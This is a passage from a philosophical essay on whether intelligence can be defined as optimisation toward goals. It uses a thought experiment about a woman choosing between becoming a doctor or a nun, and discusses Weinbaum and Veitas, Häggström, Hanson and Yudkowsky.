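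Weinbaum and Veitas propose "open-ended intelligence", a gradual process through which an agent, its surroundings and its goals all take shape. A baby learning to talk, for example, doesn't begin with a clear aim and then search for words to achieve it. The proposal draws attention to how goals form, which Legg and Hutter leave out, but it would be very hard to test. Weinbaum and Veitas concede that nobody can ever speak of the concept clearly, and it is broad enough to cover many kinds of self-organisation.

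Their objection also doesn't prove that the narrower definition is wrong. We can say what makes someone a good driver without saying where she should go. But people expect more of the word "intelligent" than of "good driver". Someone who drives skillfully to the wrong town is still a good driver, though we may hesitate to call someone intelligent if she spends forty years working skillfully on something she finds pointless by the end.

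### Wanting a good life

A defender of the optimisation definition can answer that people do have a higher goal, such as having a good life. Loving music or having a child would then be a means to that goal, and choosing well among possible ends would be ordinary optimisation. This works only if the higher goal is definite enough to rank the outcomes, and the ranking doesn't depend on which outcome the person chooses.

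Suppose a woman of twenty is deciding whether to become a doctor or a nun, and that either life would change what she cares about. She might rate them like this:

| | By the values she would have as a doctor | By the values she would have as a nun |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a doctor | 9 | 4 |
| Life as a nun | 3 | 9 |

She can't choose by asking which life is better, because the answer depends on which set of values she uses. She could choose the life that she would rate more highly while living it, but she would rate both 9. That rule would also favour learning to want nothing but television, if she would then rate her life 10.

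She could make the goal definite by deciding that a good life is a pleasant one. Choosing between medicine and the convent would then be a difficult but well-defined prediction problem. But this assumes she has already accepted hedonism, and many people choose options they expect to make them less happy. She could also ask what she would want if fully informed. That helps if one of the lives rests on a mistake, but someone who knew everything about both might still have to decide what to care about.

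Häggström's reply to another critic, the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, has a similar gap. Lindenfors had asked why a superintelligent machine couldn't realise that protecting ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. When he wrote out that goal, he left a bracketed blank for the measure of worthiness. "A good life" also leaves that measure unspecified. If there are objective truths about what is worthwhile, they might supply it, but then intelligence would include the ability to discover them.

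Hanson's problem returns if we credit people with a higher goal after the fact, by saying that whatever goal a person adopted was her idea of a good life. Yudkowsky's answer applies here too, since knowing that a woman of twenty wants a good life would hardly help us predict whether she will become a doctor or a nun.

Still, even a vague goal can rule out many lives. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted lives she could lead. She can see that 896 of them would be bad, because they involve constant pain, loneliness or work she would hate, but she can't rank the other 128. If we count those 128 as equally good, reaching any of them scores 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. An able person may well be more likely to reach one.

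Suppose she becomes a doctor, and ten years later she can rank all 1,024 lives and puts her own fourth. She scores 8 bits. If she had become a nun, she might have put that life fourth by a nun's values and also scored 8 bits. The measure doesn't show whether she chose well between the two lives, and at twenty she didn't have either ranking to guide her.
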